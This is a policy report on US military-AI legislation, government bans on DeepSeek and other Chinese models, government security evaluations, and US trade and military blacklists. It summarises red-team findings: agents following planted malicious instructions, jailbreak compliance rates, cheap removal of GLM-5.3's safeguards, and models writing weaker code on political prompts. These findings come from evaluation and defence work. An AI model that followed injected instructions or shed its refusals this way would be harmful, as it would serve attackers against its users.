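Politicians have mainly used Congress's annual defence authorisation bill to pursue their proposals. The table below sets out the most important ones as they stood in mid-October 2026.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main terms | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
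| Bill introduced in March | Elissa Slotkin (Democrat) | Bars the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons | Slotkin expected the Senate defence bill to absorb it |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Kirsten Gillibrand (Democrat) | Bars most fully autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and AI in nuclear launch or targeting; requires senior approval for other high-risk uses | Separate bill; the Senate committee left out the ban on nuclear targeting |
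| Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act | Chris Coons and Jack Reed (Democrats) | Requires human judgment and a manual override; bans warrantless AI monitoring of people in the United States | The Senate committee's text largely follows it |
| Kelly–Subramanyam proposal | Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam (Democrats) | Requires "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force | The Senate committee adopted substantial parts |
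| Senate defence bill | Armed Services Committee | Detailed rules on autonomous weapons; no AI decision to launch a nuclear weapon | Approved in committee, 18–9 |
| House defence bill | Armed Services Committee | Tells the Pentagon to update its own policy within a year | Passed by the full House |

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Republican majority accepted the Senate provisions into the draft before the committee began amending it. Slotkin told NOTUS that this was a sign of agreement between the parties. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

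Under the Senate text, an operator must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon must record how the system selects targets and keep a register of failures and near misses. Its testing office must check that each system works against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, which raises doubts about how thorough the tests would be.

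None of this would ban fully autonomous weapons. The Senate text relies on a phrase from Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander could study an area, decide to release a weapon there, and leave it to find and strike targets on its own. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude this way.

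The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) is closer to Amodei's reasoning. It would require a manual override until AI systems are about as reliable as crewed ones. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was also based on reliability.

The surveillance provisions divide Democrats more. The Coons–Reed bill would stop the Pentagon using AI for "warrantless monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people believed to be in the United States. That wording could cover combining purchased records, the practice that worried Amodei. But the committee's version has less specific protections against domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators wanted, according to the Arms Control Association. The Coons–Reed limits also apply only to the Pentagon, not to the FBI or the immigration authorities.

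Kelly voted against the defence bill even though it contained his provision. He objected to its $1.15 trillion cost and to Trump's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

By contrast, the President signed a memorandum on 5 June, days before the committee voted, that told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Democrats wanted the directive's requirements in a statute because the Pentagon can rewrite or waive a directive. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that the current directive lets the deputy secretary waive the usual review of a new weapon in cases of urgent military need, and that the Senate text does not make clear whether that power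 would survive.

Not everyone in the administration opposed human control. In a speech at the Air Force Academy, Vance urged graduates to be "jealous and selfish about your role as the decision maker in warfare". His advice to the officers fits the Senate text quite well, but he did not endorse a law.

The House bill is much weaker. Under it, the Pentagon would write procedures to identify the commander responsible for each use of force, but would decide most of their content itself. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticised the House draft for failing to strengthen human control, which the group campaigns for.

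By 15 October, the full House had passed its 2027 defense authorization bill, but the Senate had only a committee version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A week later, the two chambers had yet to agree on a single text, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong limits in the final law.

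The defence bill could also revive the 2025 argument over state AI laws. Supporters of preemption tried to add a ban on such laws to the previous year's bill but dropped it shortly before passage. Basumallik and colleagues expected they might try again, in which case Anthropic's allies could have to decide whether to accept a bill that combined limits on military AI with a ban the company had fought.

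### Voters and critics of both sides

Democrats had some reason to think that voters agreed with them. ARI said its national poll, from earlier in 2026, found overwhelming concern about government use of AI for surveillance and about autonomous weapons without human oversight. But ARI was lobbying for limits on both, and voters who shared these concerns did not necessarily support Anthropic. They could think that Congress, rather than a software company, should impose the limits.

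Some critics thought that people arguing over Anthropic's two restrictions were missing the more immediate danger. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported that the military used Claude on the first day of the war with Iran, and that commentators speculated it had contributed to a missile strike on a school that killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed the Maven targeting system and the officials behind it, who had relied on old information about the site, more than Claude. He wrote that "people failed to update a database" and that others had built a system fast enough to make the failure lethal.

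In June Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had been involved, but that such a use would not have crossed its red lines. He was right about the contract, which prohibited autonomous killing but allowed AI to help people choose targets. The restrictions would therefore have done little in a case like this. The Senate's rules might do somewhat more, because they would require records of how a system selected its targets, but a person could still approve a strike based on bad data.

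Safety advocates had a different complaint about Anthropic. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with some people who want AI to develop faster. They accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February 2026 decision to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally.

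The safety advocates think Anthropic restrains itself too little. Their criticism weakens the common view that Anthropic represents caution in the dispute and the administration represents speed. It doesn't support the Pentagon's case, though, because Hegseth complained that Anthropic restrained the military too much.

### Trump's changing words on AI risk

Trump's position shifted in the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner.

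In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

These remarks can be reconciled, because Trump can accept that AI is dangerous and still prefer to deal with the danger through officials he controls rather than through general rules that would also bind the government. His administration had acted that way in June, when it forced Anthropic's newest models offline by letter while officials insisted that they were not licensing AI. This preference also fits his objection in February that Anthropic, a private company, had tried to set limits on the military.

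## Government bans on DeepSeek and other Chinese models

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models, and DeepSeek's free app soon topped the download charts. Within a month, authorities in Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had restricted it. They were mostly worried about where users' data went, whereas the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved a contract.

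### The first restrictions outside the United States

| Government | Authority and date | Legal ground | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Data protection authority (the Garante), 30 January 2025 | The GDPR, the EU's data protection law | DeepSeek may not process Italian users' data | Immediate effect, no end date |
| Taiwan | Digital ministry, 31 January 2025; cabinet, 3 February | 2019 rules on products that endanger national cyber security | Government agencies, public schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure | No end date |
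| Australia | Secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, 4 February 2025 | The federal government's internal security rules | DeepSeek products, apps and web services on federal systems and devices | No end date |
| South Korea | Personal Information Protection Commission, 15 February 2025 | Personal Information Protection Act | New downloads of the app; existing users could carry on | Lifted on 28 April 2025 |
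| Germany | Berlin data protection commissioner, 27 June 2025 | The GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act | A request that Apple and Google remove the app | The stores had to review the request but could refuse it |
| Czech Republic | Cyber security agency (NÚKIB) and cabinet, 9 July 2025 | Cyber security law | A ban for state bodies and a warning to operators of important systems | No end date |

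The Italian regulator, the Garante, had asked DeepSeek what data it collected, why, and where it stored the data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. This defence was weak because the GDPR covers any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Garante could therefore act without showing that anyone in China had misused the data.

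South Korea's regulator produced the most specific evidence. It found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, without their consent, to companies in China and the United States. The text of users' prompts went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by TikTok's parent, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the user experience. It stopped sending the prompts on 10 April and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to the stores later that month.

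Berlin's data protection commissioner first asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app or meet the legal conditions for sending Germans' data to China. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

The South Korean regulator could lift its suspension of DeepSeek because it had objected to practices that the company was able to change. DeepSeek cannot end the bans in Taiwan or Australia this way, because officials there objected to its exposure to the Chinese state. American judges had accepted much the same concern about Kaspersky and Russia.

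### A Chinese app and a downloaded model

Governments have accused DeepSeek of sending data to China, giving censored or slanted answers, and having weak security. How much each accusation matters depends on how people use the model.

DeepSeek's app sends users' text to the company, which Chinese authorities can order to hand it over. But DeepSeek also releases its models as open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The downloaded weights do not send anything to DeepSeek. If a hospital runs the model on its own servers and blocks outside connections, DeepSeek does not receive patients' records.

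The other two risks remain when a user downloads a model and runs it independently. A model that learned in training to avoid the subject of Tiananmen Square may still avoid it on a server in Ohio. A model that follows malicious instructions hidden in an email will also do so wherever it runs. Hosting a model also adds work. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that the organisation hosting it must handle access controls, logging and monitoring itself.

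Open weights also create a danger that a hosted app mostly avoids. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't recall the model or stop a criminal from removing the safeguards. This is true of American open-weight models as well.

The Czech agency considered these differences. Its warning covered DeepSeek's apps, websites and programming interfaces, but exempted open models that people run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers, provided outsiders can inspect the code. The Italian, German and South Korean measures concerned personal data, so in practice they applied only to the service DeepSeek ran. Australia's order covered "products" as well as apps and web services, and made no clear exception for downloaded models.

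### State bans and the defence act

Texas was the first American state to ban DeepSeek from state devices. Governor Greg Abbott announced the ban, which also covered several Chinese social media apps, on 31 January 2025. New York and Virginia followed in February. Residents of all three states could still use DeepSeek on their own phones.

In Congress, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act that month, which would have removed the app from devices across the federal government. Congress put a narrower ban into the defence authorisation act for 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The Pentagon must keep AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer, off its systems, and contractors may not use it on Pentagon work. The Pentagon can grant waivers for purposes such as research and testing. Because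 the ban depends on who developed the model, it covers copies on the Pentagon's own servers as well as the app.

A broader bipartisan bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would bar all federal agencies from using AI made by companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party or other foreign adversaries. According to MeriTalk, an agency could get an exception only with approval from Congress and the White House budget office. Republican John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, was still calling for a federal ban in November 2026, so Congress had apparently not enacted one by then.

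Moolenaar chairs the House Select Committee on China, which published its own investigation of DeepSeek on 16 April 2025. The committee reported that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government had listed as a Chinese military company, and that DeepSeek covertly altered its answers to match Chinese Communist Party propaganda. The committee also considered it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully trained on American models' answers, and said the company appeared to use restricted Nvidia chips.

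The first two findings concern a danger to people who use DeepSeek. The other two are about how the company built its models, and they led to a different remedy, which is wider and better-enforced export controls. PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* lists these controls among the committee's main recommendations.

### Government tests, from DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

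CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tested Claude Fable's safeguards, published its first study of DeepSeek in autumn 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

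CAISI measures slant by asking a model questions on a set of political topics and calculating the average number of Communist Party talking points its answers agree with. CAISI (2025) used an enlarged version of this test in December 2025. The score shows whether a model is a trustworthy source on Chinese politics, but it is much less informative about whether the model can do unrelated tasks, such as summarising a complaint about a holiday flat. This may be why censorship has not put off customers abroad, a finding reported in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026).

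DeepSeek has since replaced those models. In the spring of 2026, CAISI (2026) tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two whose questions were not public. It combined the results using a method from school testing, which gives each model *i* an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability equals difficulty.

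On the resulting scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report suggested a gap of about two months. V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

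By summer, the testers were paying more attention to hacking ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released in June. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so its results do not cover Z.ai's hosted service. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it could, and CAISI counted how many of 16 levels of control it gained. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent of the possible total, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 57 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

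GLM-5.2's security results were mixed, but better than DeepSeek's in 2025. None of the published hijacking attacks CAISI tried on it succeeded, and it withstood custom attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious requests, but never refused to build an attack when the request was presented as a technical task. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The claim that Chinese models are insecure is therefore too broad to justify banning all of them.

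In July the UK's AI Security Institute joined CAISI to test Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the browser test, ahead of GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 tries, while the best models did so about 20 times.

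The testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so a real company with a security team would be harder to break into.

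Open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Z.ai considered its next model, GLM-5.3, so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test on 30 October and found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported.

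These tests measured what the models can do and how easily people can misuse or trick them. Most of the findings would matter just as much if the developer were not Chinese. The published results include no evidence of a backdoor, though standard benchmarks would be unlikely to reveal one.

### Training on American models' answers

American officials also object to how Chinese companies reached this level. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of large-scale distillation, or training on American models' answers. The agencies alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, "likely with Chinese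 government awareness".

The agencies described how this works. American developers don't offer their models in China, so the companies buy access through a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They spread requests across many accounts and cloud services, switch routes when one is blocked, and try to get the models to reveal their step-by-step reasoning. Teams share premium subscriptions to cut costs. The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data acquired this way. They advised American companies to look for suspicious usage, share information, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

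OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have reported such campaigns, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. These companies compete with the Chinese developers but also hold the usage records. In June, researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek may have used both for later versions of its V3 model, but the dates as written cannot be right. The list of models that Moonshot used includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for free. The agencies also said that Moonshot took "significant"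 data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable was publicly available for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out, so Moonshot could have used its data late in training but would have had little time.

The accused companies have said little. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained some text written by OpenAI's models, but said they had not included it on purpose. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about Graphistry's suggestion, according to the Axios article *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

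The legal position is less clear than words like "theft" suggest. The agencies called distillation a legitimate and useful technique, and the clearest wrong they identified was a breach of the American companies' terms of use. Using fake accounts to get around a block could be more serious. Either way, the charge concerns unfair competition and lost technological advantage, which gives Washington a reason to penalise the developers but does not show that a company running their models is in danger.

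### The two House chairmen's report

By 2026, many American companies were doing that. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, began an investigation in April and published the results on 20 November, using three companies as examples (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026).

According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and running costs. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

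The third example is the most awkward for the industry. Anysphere, which makes the popular coding tool Cursor, sells a model called Composer 2 under its own name but built it on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out. A customer who wanted to avoid Chinese AI could have bought Composer 2 without knowing where the underlying model came from.

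The chairmen compared this to Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argued that AI models would be harder to remove, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones.

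The chairmen also raised security concerns. An American developer had found GLM-5.3 about as good at building complete attacks as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. Testers cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. The chairmen pointed to a wave of hacks of South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

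Their twelve recommendations include an American programme for open-weight models, a standard for recording a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want the government to give American developers of open models access to federal computing power, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. In Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, agreed with their assessment of the problem, saying that companies under cost pressure "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues".

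### The case against restrictions

Start-ups have the most to lose from limits on Chinese open-weight models, and nearly 200 of them, calling themselves the Little Tech Association, wrote to the government in the summer to oppose such limits. *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026), published by the Communist Party's People's Daily Online, presented their letter as a vote of confidence in Chinese AI. The start-ups argued more narrowly that American developers need access to whatever open models exist. In *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts told Global Times, another state outlet, that the inquiry was political and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. CAISI's price comparison gives some support to the point about costs.

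The chairmen overstated the comparison with Huawei, because replacing a model doesn't require removing equipment from phone masts. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep using it if the developer raises prices or Beijing restricts new versions, although it would miss later improvements.

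Evidence of hidden functions is thin. The chairmen cited independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This fault is troubling, but it could be an accidental effect of training a model to avoid those topics. The chairmen also warned that Chinese models may behave in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is true of every large model, and the Pentagon's lawyers said much the same about Claude, but there is more reason to worry when the developer answers to a rival government. The classified annex may contain stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it.

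The committees accepted that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. That risk was the main reason for the first bans in 2025. They also described Chinese military tenders for DeepSeek and other models, some from families that American companies use. The tenders are weak evidence of danger to Airbnb, since anyone, including the Chinese military, can download the same files.

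The proposed bans would do little to reduce the real danger of hacking. Forbidding a federal contractor to use GLM-5.3 does not stop a criminal from downloading it, and could deprive the contractor of a cheap tool for finding security flaws in its own systems. Better defences would help more, regardless of who made the attacker's model.

The strongest proposals aim to identify which AI models are in use. With a bill of materials, Cursor's customers would have known about Moonshot's model and could have decided for themselves whether it mattered. The administration may be moving in that direction. Two days before the chairmen published their report, Reuters reported that officials were considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, hoping to discourage that use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

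## Chinese AI companies on American trade and military lists

Most of the bans on DeepSeek restrict potential users of its models, but American officials also keep two lists aimed at companies themselves. Suppliers need a licence to export to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Pentagon may not buy from a company on its Section 1260H list of alleged Chinese military companies. Zhipu is on the Entity List, and Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are on the Section 1260H list. DeepSeek and Moonshot were apparently on neither list in late November 2026, although officials had reportedly approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025.

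### How the Entity List works

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides which companies go on the Entity List. Under the January 2025 rule that listed Zhipu, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on "specific and articulable facts", that a company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add a company by majority vote and without prior notice, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

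Anyone who wants to send a listed company American goods, software or technology needs a licence, which the department refuses by default in Zhipu's case. The requirement also covers many products made abroad with American parts or technology. It does not stop a listed company from selling its own products. American firms can still download models that Zhipu has published, and the list itself does not prevent anyone from buying Zhipu's shares.

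The committee has to name each legal entity separately, so it listed Zhipu as ten companies. In September 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would automatically cover companies at least half owned by listed ones, but suspended it in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, a new Zhipu subsidiary would not automatically need a licence to receive American chips that unlisted Chinese companies can buy without one.

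A listed company can ask the committee to remove it, but any one department can block the request. The Export Control Reform Act rules out most ordinary challenges to decisions made under it, which makes suing difficult, as it did in Anthropic's export dispute.

### Zhipu and the Beijing Academy after their listings

The Commerce Department announced Zhipu's listing on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) that it listed Zhipu for helping China modernise its military through advanced AI research. The official rule gives no details of any military customer, contract or model. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

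MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would damage business confidence in the company. Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai abroad, nevertheless floated on the Hong Kong stock exchange a year later. It released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and then GLM-5.3, which rivalled Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. If the listing was meant to stop Zhipu from making models with military uses, it had not done so by the time GLM-5.3 was released.

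The listing may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how good GLM-5.3 would have been if Zhipu had been free to buy from American suppliers. But the United States already restricted sales of the most advanced chips to all of China, so the listing took away less than it might seem. Zhipu could still use Chinese chips and the hardware it already owned. If the American agencies' September advisory on distillation is right, Zhipu was also training on American models' answers, which it got through intermediaries who probably did not apply for licences.

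The department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, in March 2025. The academy was in a group of organisations that the department linked to AI, supercomputers and chips for customers close to the Chinese military. The academy called the listing a mistake and asked the department to withdraw it. The committee has not announced the removal of either the academy or Zhipu.

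### How the Section 1260H list works

Congress created the Section 1260H list in the defence authorisation act for 2021. The Secretary of Defense must publish the list every year until the end of 2030. Since an amendment in 2024, the secretary must also give a reason for listing each company. In June 2026 the deputy secretary made the listing decisions.

To qualify, a company must do commercial business, operate directly or indirectly in the United States, and have a tie to the Chinese state. The Chinese military or certain government bodies may own, control or be affiliated with the company, or it may be a "military-civil fusion contributor", a reference to China's policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces. A company can be a contributor if it takes state research aid connected to military planning, is based in a special industrial zone, or is affiliated with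 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates the Chinese technology industry.

Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing contracts with listed companies. Cleary Gottlieb (2026), a law firm, expected this to have little immediate effect because of the kind of companies on the list. A ban on buying their products through other suppliers starts in June 2027 and may matter more. An analyst quoted by investingLive (2026) said it could force American defence suppliers to drop listed Chinese firms. The Department of Homeland Security is also barred from giving listed companies contracts, grants or loans, and the Energy Department faces a similar ban.

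The Pentagon may also no longer contract with a company whose lobbyists work for a listed company (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Defence contractors therefore have good reason to avoid any lobbying firm with a listed client.

The list can deter Americans from investing in a company or using its products, though it does not bar them from doing either. Holland & Knight (2026) warned that a listed company is more likely to be added to a separate Treasury list, which restricts American investors, and that selling to it may raise problems under the export rules on military customers.

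A company can ask to be removed from the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies by emailing its arguments and evidence. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) sets no deadline for a reply. The same notice removed ten entities without giving reasons. Even so, the list grew from 134 to 188 entities, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*.

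### Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu

The Pentagon has put three of China's largest AI developers on the list.

| Company | Added | Stated reason in the June 2026 notice | Company's answer | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | January 2025 | Indirect affiliation with the Chinese military | The listing was a mistake | Listed again in June 2026 |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Indirect affiliation with SASAC, the body that oversees state-owned companies; affiliation with MIIT | It is not a military company; it has sued | Still listed; a court has suspended the lobbying restriction |
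| Baidu | June 2026 | The same as Alibaba | The designation is baseless | Still listed |

The Pentagon's published reasons are very thin. It gave the same explanation for Alibaba, Baidu and SenseTime, which is known for facial recognition, changing only the name, and did not say what any of the affiliations consisted of. MIIT regulates their whole industry, so it would be surprising if companies this large had no dealings with it. The Pentagon may have much better classified evidence, but investors and customers have to rely on what it publishes.

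The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list on 8 June 2026, after months of uncertainty for both companies. In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg had told congressional leaders the month before that both belonged on it. On 13 February 2026 the Pentagon posted a list with their names and withdrew it within minutes, as Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026) reported. The brief appearance unsettled the companies' share prices. Alibaba says it spent the following months sending the Pentagon evidence and got no reply, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency.

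Alibaba sued in San Jose later that month, arguing that the designation had no basis in fact or law and that the Pentagon had not used a fair process (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). It also said it was losing backers in the United States. Alibaba said in a statement that the label "casts a shadow over every US relationship the company maintains" (Global Times, 2026, *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*).

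Alibaba quickly lost many of its lobbyists because of the lobbying restriction, but accounts differ on how. All of them dropped the company, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026). *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) cites a source who said Alibaba had fired dozens of them. The judge gave Alibaba a temporary reprieve in July and a preliminary injunction on 26 October. The injunction bars the government from refusing a contractor Pentagon work because it deals with a firm that lobbies for Alibaba. The lawsuit over the listing itself continues.

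### How much evidence the Pentagon needs

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, won the best-known early case in 2021. The Pentagon had put it on a predecessor of the Section 1260H list, which then barred Americans from investing in the companies on it. The Pentagon mainly cited Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and an award its founder had received from the Chinese government. Judge Rudolph Contreras found this evidence inadequate and read "affiliated" as requiring common ownership or effective control. He suspended the designation in March 2021, and the Pentagon dropped it two months later. His reading would help Alibaba if the judge in San Jose adopted it.

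Later companies found it harder to get off the Pentagon's list. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars, sued after the Pentagon listed it in January 2024. That summer the Pentagon was reported to be dropping the listing because government lawyers doubted they could defend it, according to the trade newsletter WTTL. The Pentagon canceled the listing in October but immediately relisted Hesai with additional evidence.

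Judge Paul Friedman upheld the new listing in July 2025. He rejected the Pentagon's broadest reading of the law and accepted Hesai's definition of a "defense industrial base", Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. But he held that a company did not have to supply that base to qualify.

Friedman also ruled against DJI, the world's largest drone maker, that September. The law firm White & Case concluded that a company needs the right factual record to overcome the "strong deference" judges give the government on national security.

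DJI's appeal shows that the Pentagon can meet its burden of proof with little evidence. Judge Garcia (2026) wrote the opinion in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* for a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit on 14 August. The Pentagon had to show that DJI was knowingly receiving Chinese government help through programmes connected to military planning. In the public file, it relied on a news article reporting that a state planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers". According to the article, these centres received tax breaks and cash subsidies of 5 million to 15 million yuan.

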